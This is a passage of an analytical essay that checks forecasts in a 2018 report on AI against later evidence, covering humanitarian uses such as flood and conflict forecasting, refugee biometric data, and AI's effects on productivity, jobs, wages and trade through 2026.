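Floods are easier to forecast than wars because rivers follow physical laws and nobody is trying to surprise the forecaster. But most of the world's rivers have no gauge, which makes their floods harder to forecast. Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on records from 5,680 gauges and tested it on rivers left out of the training data. In *Nature* in March 2024, they reported that its forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were at least as reliable as the leading global system's same-day estimates. By then, Google was publishing flood forecasts for more than 80 countries. This is the clearest support for Roff's view that AI would help people know about threats in advance.

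She also expected machines to "comprehend text" instead of counting words, which she thought would improve programs like EMBERS. Her evidence was a DeepMind system that correctly answered about 64 per cent of questions on a document. Large language models now read and summarise documents in dozens of languages, so the first half of her forecast has come true.

There is little evidence yet for the second half. One entry in the VIEWS challenge still reduced six million newspaper articles to 15 topics, based on which words occur together. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) describes a more direct attempt, which gave a language model news summaries and recent death counts before it forecast the next month. According to Nemkova and Indukuri's *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026), that study showed that neither a model's own knowledge nor the retrieved material was enough alone.

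In their own test, a model forecast whether deaths in five countries at war would rise by more than 30 per cent over the next two weeks. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.28 when it answered once, and 0.38 when it first identified why it was uncertain and then took a step suited to that reason, such as comparing conflicting sources. Deaths rose that much in 21 per cent of the 310 cases, so always answering "yes" would have scored about 0.35.

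Models that rely on memory can do little better than such blanket answers. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.3 predicted every escalation in seven countries that get little news coverage, but only about a quarter of its warnings were right. Its warnings would have been right just as often if it had predicted escalation every time. Both papers used models from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

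Roff thought AI would be needed to make sense of a growing mass of data. She relayed Microsoft's forecast of 4.7 billion internet users by 2025, which was too low. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, put the number at about 6 billion, or roughly three-quarters of humanity. Her figure of 50 billion connected devices was too high. The research firm IoT Analytics counted about 21 billion in 2025, excluding phones and computers. Including them would still leave the total well below 50 billion.

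### Peacekeepers and planning software

Roff reported that the UN needed six to 12 months to plan and field a credible peacekeeping mission. The UN's Department of Field Support handled forecasting, staffing and supplies for missions, and she saw "no ostensible reason" why planning software could not meet its main objectives. Using it would automate most of the department's work and might get troops into the field faster.

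The department closed at the end of 2018, and a new Department of Operational Support took over most of its work. There is no sign that AI now does most of that work. The claim's deadline has not passed, but Roff's own account already shows its weakness. She blamed the delays on bureaucratic politics and a budget that did not grow. She also noted that detailed planning started only after the political hurdles were cleared, so even instant planning would not shorten the earlier delays.

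Deployment times are hard to compare, because the UN launched no large new peacekeeping mission between 2014 and the end of 2025. Haiti offers a partial test. Its government asked for an international force in October 2022, and a year later the Security Council authorised one outside the UN's own peacekeeping system. The first Kenyan police arrived in June 2024, after a search for a country willing to lead the force and a Kenyan court ruling against the deployment. By late 2025 only about 1,000 of the planned 2,500 personnel had arrived, and the force was short of money. In October 2025 UN officials said they would cut about a quarter of the peacekeepers in existing missions, because member states, above all the United States, had not paid what they owed.

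Planning algorithms have been more useful where an agency already had the money and permission to act. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, uses mathematical optimisation to choose which foods to buy, where to buy them and how to move them. It says this and related tools had saved more than $150 million by 2021. Roff described a similar use, though she expected charities and civil society groups to be the best places to try it.

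### Warnings without money

Famine is a good test of whether crisis response is limited more by foresight or by the means to act, because warning systems already exist. In Sudan and Gaza, better prediction would not have opened the roads to aid. In June 2024 the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, a UN-backed system for grading hunger, warned that 14 areas of Sudan were at risk of famine. Its review committee confirmed famine in the Zamzam camp in Darfur weeks later. In May 2025 the system warned that all of Gaza was at risk, after Israel had let in no aid for more than two months. In August it confirmed famine in Gaza City and the surrounding area, a finding Israel rejected.

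The UN and its partners appealed for about $47 billion in humanitarian funding for 2025 and received roughly $12 billion, the least in a decade. For 2026 they asked for $33 billion, although needs had not fallen by as much. Funding cuts also disrupted early warning of crises. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which the United States had funded since the 1980s, went offline in January 2025 when the US government froze foreign aid, and only partly resumed later that year.

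Even when forecasts are free, it is hard to tell whether they change anything. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to a donor, says that the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS in their planning, but that PRIO has "no means to know exactly what role" the forecasts play in decisions. One possible exception is a project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to build the forecasts into the rules for releasing aid. If it works, a warning could trigger a payment without further meetings, provided someone had already put money in the fund.

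Cummings and her co-authors recommended that companies, foundations and governments pay for humanitarian AI, since it was unlikely to make a quick profit. Within months of the report, Microsoft promised $40 million for it over five years and Google opened a $25 million competition for socially useful AI. A UN-hosted fund later gave PRIO $700,000 over 30 months to extend VIEWS from forecasting deaths to forecasting how many people need help, and the new forecasts were still unfinished at the end of 2025. By comparison, EMBERS alone had a contract for over $15 million from an American intelligence agency. Funding for humanitarian AI was small, and the aid budgets needed to act on its output shrank.

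### Diagnosis in Nairobi

Roff's third constraint was the capacity to act, and health was one of her more hopeful examples. She wrote that AI already recognised some cancers faster and more accurately than people did, and that phones might let millions more people diagnose their own health problems.

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, ran a large field study with OpenAI. Some clinicians had a tool that used GPT-4o to check their notes during visits. It showed a green, yellow or red signal and interrupted the clinician only for red. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and independent doctors who did not treat the patients reviewed a sample. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The share of patients who later said they felt no better did not differ significantly between the two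 groups.

The result supports Roff only in part, because it shows AI helping trained staff in a lower-income setting, while she imagined patients using phones where no clinic was near. OpenAI helped write the study of its own product, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

### Refugees' fingerprints

Roff warned that the biometric data that agencies collect from refugees to prevent fraud "could also be used for political oppression". Her claim that there was no discussion of data protection was too strong, since the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, had published a data protection policy in 2015. Her point that compliance was weak holds up better.

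In June 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had given Myanmar's government the details of at least 830,000 Rohingya refugees, including fingerprints and photographs, so that it could assess them for return. The refugees had fled mass killings by Myanmar's army, and Bangladesh and UNHCR had registered them jointly. Of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed, 23 said nobody had told them the data would be used for anything but access to aid. UNHCR replied that staff had explained the sharing and asked for consent.

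When the Taliban took power in Afghanistan in August 2021, they captured American devices holding fingerprints and iris scans and gained control of the former government's databases. Human Rights Watch later described cases in which the Taliban appeared to use biometric checks to look for former soldiers and officials. Armies and ministries had collected the data, so the case shows the danger of such databases more than a failure by aid agencies.

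Kenya is the clearest case of aid data harming the people in it. Tens of thousands of Kenyans had registered as refugees to get food during droughts. When they applied for national identity cards, officials found their fingerprints in the refugee database and turned them away. Roff's warning has partly come true. Kenyans lost rights because of aid data, and data on the Rohingya reached the government persecuting them, though there is no public proof that Myanmar used it to track anyone down. AI played little part, since ordinary fingerprint matching was enough.

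### Open to whom?

Roff wanted AI for human security to be open source, so that its benefits would not belong to "an elite few", and a footnote cited OpenAI as one attempt at this. But in February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse, and from 2020 it sold access to the much larger GPT-3 without publishing it. In August 2025 it released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2.

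Other companies supplied much of what Roff asked for. Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek have published the weights of capable models, the numbers a model learns in training. An aid agency can therefore run one on its own computers without sending refugees' records to an outside company, which helps protect the privacy Roff was concerned about. But she also asked to know what data developers used and what assumptions they made, and publishing weights reveals neither. In the same footnote, she noted that governments and corporations held most of the data needed for powerful AI. They still do, and an agency that downloads a free model still depends on a company to release the next one.

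## The economy: productivity, jobs, wages and trade

Cukier's chapter of the report covers output, work and trade. He expected AI to create a great deal of wealth, but did not expect that wealth to be shared more equally. By December 2026, American productivity was growing at about its long-run average and total employment had held up. AI seemed to have affected young office workers most, while Cukier's main examples had been drivers and welders.

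### A boom that might not show

Cukier saw "a good chance" that AI would bring a productivity boom, perhaps on the scale of electricity or computing. He also argued that official figures would miss much of it, because GDP counts only what people pay for. His example was Google's free translation service, which became much more accurate in 2016. Someone who uses it instead of hiring a translator still gets a translation, but GDP falls by the translator's fee.

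This argument makes the forecast hard to refute, because slow growth in measured productivity could mean that the gains went unmeasured. The argument is also weaker for businesses than for consumers. GDP counts only final products, and a translation that a company buys is an input to another product. If the company switches to the free service and keeps its prices, its contribution to GDP rises by the fee it saves. Total output stays the same but takes fewer hours of work, so measured productivity rises.

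The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated the value that consumers get from generative AI without paying for it by asking Americans how much money they would want for giving it up for a month. They put the total benefit at $97 billion for 2024. That was about 0.3 per cent of American GDP, so adding it to GDP would not reveal a boom.

Cukier also misreported a paper he cited as a reason for caution. He wrote that productivity lagged between 1995 and 2004, when companies were rapidly adopting computers, but it grew unusually fast in those years and slowed afterwards. The paper, by David Byrne of the Federal Reserve and colleagues, found little evidence that mismeasurement explained the slowdown. Computers brought a productivity boom decades after businesses first bought them, so a slow start for AI is weak evidence against his forecast.

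The latest figures show solid productivity growth but no boom. Output per hour in American business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates are erratic, and the rise over the whole year was 2.1 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) also puts the average since 1947 at 2.1 per cent a year, and growth between 2007 and 2019 at 1.5 per cent. In a later release, the Bureau raised its estimate of growth since the end of 2019 to 2.2 per cent a year. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, reports 2.7 per cent a year from early 2023 to late 2025, but this overstates the trend because productivity had fallen in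 2022.

The official figures do not measure how much of this growth comes from AI. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the jump in productivity in the third quarter of 2025 to heavy business investment in AI. The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* described AI adoption as still limited, with early signs of a benefit in large firms. Cukier gave no date for the boom, and the forecast is not yet due.

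### The trillion-dollar forecasts

Cukier cited several estimates of AI's value from banks and consultancies and called them "eye-watering". For comparison, the IMF put world GDP in 2025 at about $117 trillion.

| Forecast | Amount | Share of 2025 world GDP | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, 2015: robotics and AI | $14–33 trillion a year by 2025 | 12–28% | Not borne out |
| McKinsey, 2013: robotics, AI and data-intensive industry | $10–25 trillion a year by 2025 | 9–21% | Not borne out |
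| McKinsey, 2013: driverless cars and trucks | $0.2–1.9 trillion a year by 2025 | 0.2–1.6% | Not borne out |
| Analysis Group, 2016: AI | $1.5–3 trillion in total, 2016–26 | Not comparable | Too vague to score |
| PwC, 2017: AI | World GDP up to 14% higher in 2030 | Not comparable | Not yet due |
| Accenture, 2016: AI | US growth of 4.6% in 2035 instead of 2.6% | Not comparable | Not yet due |

McKinsey's range for 2025 is far higher than what AI companies earned that year. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in less than $20 billion, under 0.2 per cent of McKinsey's low figure. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, sold over $200 billion of products in the year to January 2026, about 2 per cent of the low figure.

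McKinsey's "potential economic impact" differs from revenue because it includes consumer surplus, the gap between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay. If someone pays $100 for software worth $1,000 to them, the seller's revenue is $100 and the consumer surplus is $900. McKinsey's measure also differs from GDP, which leaves out benefits such as time saved at home. McKinsey did not adjust its estimates for how likely they were to come true.

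American productivity has grown about 0.7 percentage points a year faster since the end of 2019 than it did between 2007 and 2019, which adds up to about 4 per cent over six years. Even on the generous assumption that AI caused all of this and that the whole world gained as much, the extra output in 2025 would have been about $5 trillion, half of McKinsey's low figure. McKinsey's range was far too high as a forecast of value actually produced in 2025. It could hardly be wrong if read as a statement about potential, but that reading makes it little use for planning.

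Cukier wrote that McKinsey and Bank of America had used different methods. But the bank's range is the same as the total McKinsey published in 2013 for 12 technologies, including batteries, gene sequencing and new ways to extract oil and gas. The bank probably borrowed the figure, so the two forecasts do not support each other.

Driverless vehicles have fallen far short of even McKinsey's low estimate. Waymo gave about 14 million paid rides in 2025. At $20 each, they would have brought in $280 million, about 0.14% of that estimate. Fewer crashes and time freed from driving add to the value, but nowhere near enough to close the gap.

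### Why one study found 47 per cent and another 9

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University concluded that 47 per cent of American jobs were susceptible to automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. A program trained on those answers then gave all 702 occupations a probability of being automated, and the 47 per cent is the share of workers in occupations that scored above 70 per cent.

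In 2016, three economists writing for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, kept the 70 per cent threshold but used a survey of what people did at work to give each worker a separate probability. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent chance of automation, so they counted every clerk as at risk. In the survey, only about a quarter of these clerks did their jobs with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Such tasks lower a worker's probability, often to below the threshold. Across 21 countries, an average of 9 per cent of workers remained above it.

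Cukier was right to prefer the task-based method, because employers automate tasks, and people with the same job title often do different tasks. But the OECD economists who used it built on Frey and Osborne's judgements of what computers could do in 2013, when no program could write a competent report. Neither study predicted how many jobs would be lost.

### Jobs that never opened

Cukier concluded from the lower figure that "jobs won't disappear, but they will be different". Most employers' accounts fit this so far. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) describes a US Census Bureau survey that asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the round that ended in February 2026, 95.7 per cent reported no change, 2.3 per cent an increase and 2.0 per cent a decrease. The survey counts businesses instead of workers, and a manager who leaves a post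 empty may not see that as an effect of AI.

Payroll records can reflect jobs that employers never filled. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the group where a model could do the most.

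For workers aged 22 to 25 the picture was much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Had the exposed jobs kept pace, the index would stand at 1.10 instead of 0.89, so the shortfall is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19 per cent.

A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The falls were largest in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks.

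Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. It is larger in the ADP data, which over-represent big firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. As evidence for AI's role, the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms.

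Two other analyses found little effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's household survey to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026, even counting those who wanted a job but were not looking for one. A survey with few recent graduates can miss a modest effect. In October the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). These findings can be consistent with the payroll study, because a graduate who works in a shop after failing to get a programming job is not unemployed.

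In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, published a report on office work as a whole with the non-profit RAISE US. The researchers projected the 2005 to 2019 growth in white-collar jobs forward to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers attribute the gap to people whom employers never hired, and say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of it.

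The size of the gap depends heavily on how the trend is drawn and which jobs are counted. An earlier estimate by the institute's own chief economist, Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs*, was twice as large. The timing also makes AI less likely to be the original cause. White-collar employment peaked in April 2023, and that September only 3.7 per cent of American businesses told the Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) suggests the causes are a mix of earlier overhiring, streamlined work and cost-cutting in anticipation of AI, which would mean that AI can reduce hiring before it does any of the work.

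Cukier's view has proved partly right. Total employment has held up, and many jobs are changing. *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice* (Greathouse, 2026) cites a survey in which more than a third of entry-level jobs required AI skills, nearly three times the share in autumn 2025. But Cukier did not foresee that young people might be shut out of work while older workers kept their jobs.

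The verdict could still change. Goldman Sachs thinks the wave of AI layoffs that didn't arrive in 2026 is only delayed (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Anthropic has outlined three levels of disruption to American jobs, and *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that a fifth of white-collar jobs could go within four years. McKinsey expects more jobs to be created than lost over the next decade, but its *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million Americans may have to change occupation, and that only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. Cukier had worried about this mismatch between people's skills and the available jobs.

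### Drivers, welders and paralegals

Cukier called drivers the "emblematic case". By his count, 3.5 million Americans drove trucks, another 500,000 drove school buses and 230,000 drove taxis. The government's narrower count of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.9 million in 2016 to 2.2 million in 2024. The number of welders also grew, from about 400,000 to 460,000.

Cukier expected the cost of a welding robot to fall from $8 an hour to about 80 cents by 2030, because computing had become cheaper at a similar rate. There is still time before 2030, but the forecast looks unlikely to come true. The Boston Consulting Group, which gave a more cautious estimate of $2, had found that the price of a welding robot system fell by only about a quarter between 2005 and 2014. Much of the cost is in metal, motors and installation, which get cheaper more slowly than chips.

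According to Hvylya's *Harvard economist spots an anomaly in the US job market*, the economist Lawrence Katz told *The New York Times* that a weak job market usually hits blue-collar and service workers hardest, but that knowledge workers are struggling this time. Cukier partly anticipated this when he doubted the standard advice to teach more science and technology, because AI was advancing quickly in those subjects.

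He used paralegals to show that software can increase employment in a job by making the work cheaper. Their number kept growing, from about 285,000 in 2016 to 375,000 in 2024, much faster than the workforce as a whole, though the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects little or no growth in paralegal jobs from 2024 to 2034. His other example, bank staff, has held up poorly. Cash machines did not reduce the number of American bank tellers for decades, but their number then fell from about 500,000 in 2016 to 365,000 in 2022 as customers moved to banking by phone and computer.

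### Social skills and pay

Cukier thought people would keep the work that needs empathy or judgement, and named education, health care and sales. Later evidence partly supports this. Health care and social assistance supplied most of the new American jobs in 2025, though an ageing population explains much of that. Sales looks less safe, since Ramírez and colleagues list it among the occupations likely to shrink. Customer service workers also deal with people all day, yet their jobs are among the most exposed to AI.

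His point about tacit knowledge, the skills people have but cannot fully explain, has held up better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on written-down knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge.

Cukier saw a consensus that "wages may suffer", because firms would invest in machines unless people worked for less. The word "may" and the lack of a date make this too vague to score. The evidence so far is mixed. Employers in the ADP data have adjusted by hiring fewer people, with no comparable change in base pay. But workers' share of the income from American business fell to about 54 per cent in late 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. That fits his argument about machines, although the share has been falling since about 2000, long before language models.

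### Factories and trade

Cukier warned that automation could bring factories back to rich countries. Poor countries would then lose the kind of export jobs through which Japan, South Korea and others had grown rich, and world trade would shrink.

That has not happened. World trade in goods and services grew from about $25 trillion in 2018 to over $35 trillion in 2025, and was roughly 30 per cent of world GDP in both years. Vietnam, for example, is still climbing the ladder he described, and its goods exports rose from about $244 billion in 2018 to over $400 billion in 2024. AI has even added to trade. The World Trade Organization found that chips, servers and other AI-related goods accounted for nearly half of the growth in goods trade in the first half of 2025.

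His argument began with the prediction that automation would make manufacturing in rich countries much cheaper. This has not happened in the United States, where manufacturing productivity grew by only 0.3 per cent a year between the end of 2019 and late 2025, while the labour cost of each unit of output rose by 3.7 per cent a year, according to The Productivity Institute. Subsidies and tariffs did more than cheap robots to bring chip factories to Arizona.

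Cukier suggested that China might remain a low-cost producer through "its forte in bots" instead of cheap labour, and this has proved correct. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54 per cent of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The United States installed about 34,000. China's surplus in goods trade passed $1 trillion in 2025, though state support for industry and weak spending at home also contributed.

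### Two AI powers and everyone else

The investor Kai-Fu Lee argued in 2017 that every country except the United States and China would become economically dependent on one of them for AI. Cukier called this "overly cynical". He thought there was a good chance that AI would not substantially change the economic balance among nations if they adopted it at roughly the same pace, as they had with mobile phones.

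Shares of world GDP support Cukier's forecast so far. Between 2018 and 2025 the American share rose from about 24 to 26 per cent, and China's stayed at around 16 per cent. But his condition has not held. Microsoft estimated that about 25 per cent of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against 14 per cent in poorer ones, and that the gap was growing.

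Lee was closer to the truth about who controls the technology. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. The American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which shows that it is willing to use this lead. But American companies also depend on other countries, relying on factories in Taiwan to make their best chips and on Dutch machines to print them. The mass joblessness Lee predicted in populous countries has not happened.

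Cukier thought that Africa and Latin America would lag because they lacked data and algorithms. Anyone can now download capable models, so algorithms are less of an obstacle than he expected. Computing power is a bigger obstacle, and Oxford researchers found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

The 2018 report urged governments to build their own AI expertise so that it would not stay concentrated in the United States and China. Some have tried. India approved a programme worth about $1.2 billion in 2024, and France has a serious AI developer, Mistral. But Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from Europe.

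### AI as a grievance

Cukier predicted that if people blamed AI for unemployment, politicians would attack the technology and use it as a pretext for protectionism. AI has become a public grievance even though mass unemployment has not occurred. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Hollywood writers won limits on studios' use of AI after a 148-day strike in 2023.

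He noted that Trump blamed immigrants and trade for lost jobs, but not automation. In December 2024 Trump, then president-elect, backed American dockworkers against automated ports and said the savings were not worth the harm to workers. Protectionism also increased, but Trump justified the steep tariffs of 2025 mainly by trade deficits and other countries' trade practices rather than automation, so the prediction is only partly borne out.

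Both Democrats and Republicans now worry about AI's effect on jobs. The Democrat Gina Raimondo and the Republican Eric Holcomb, both former governors, lead RAISE US, which helps workers retrain. About two dozen companies and philanthropies support it, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). Cukier discussed a universal basic income as the most ambitious way to share AI's gains. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, would spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on creating jobs in care, education and public services, and would rely less on cash payments to people who lose their work.
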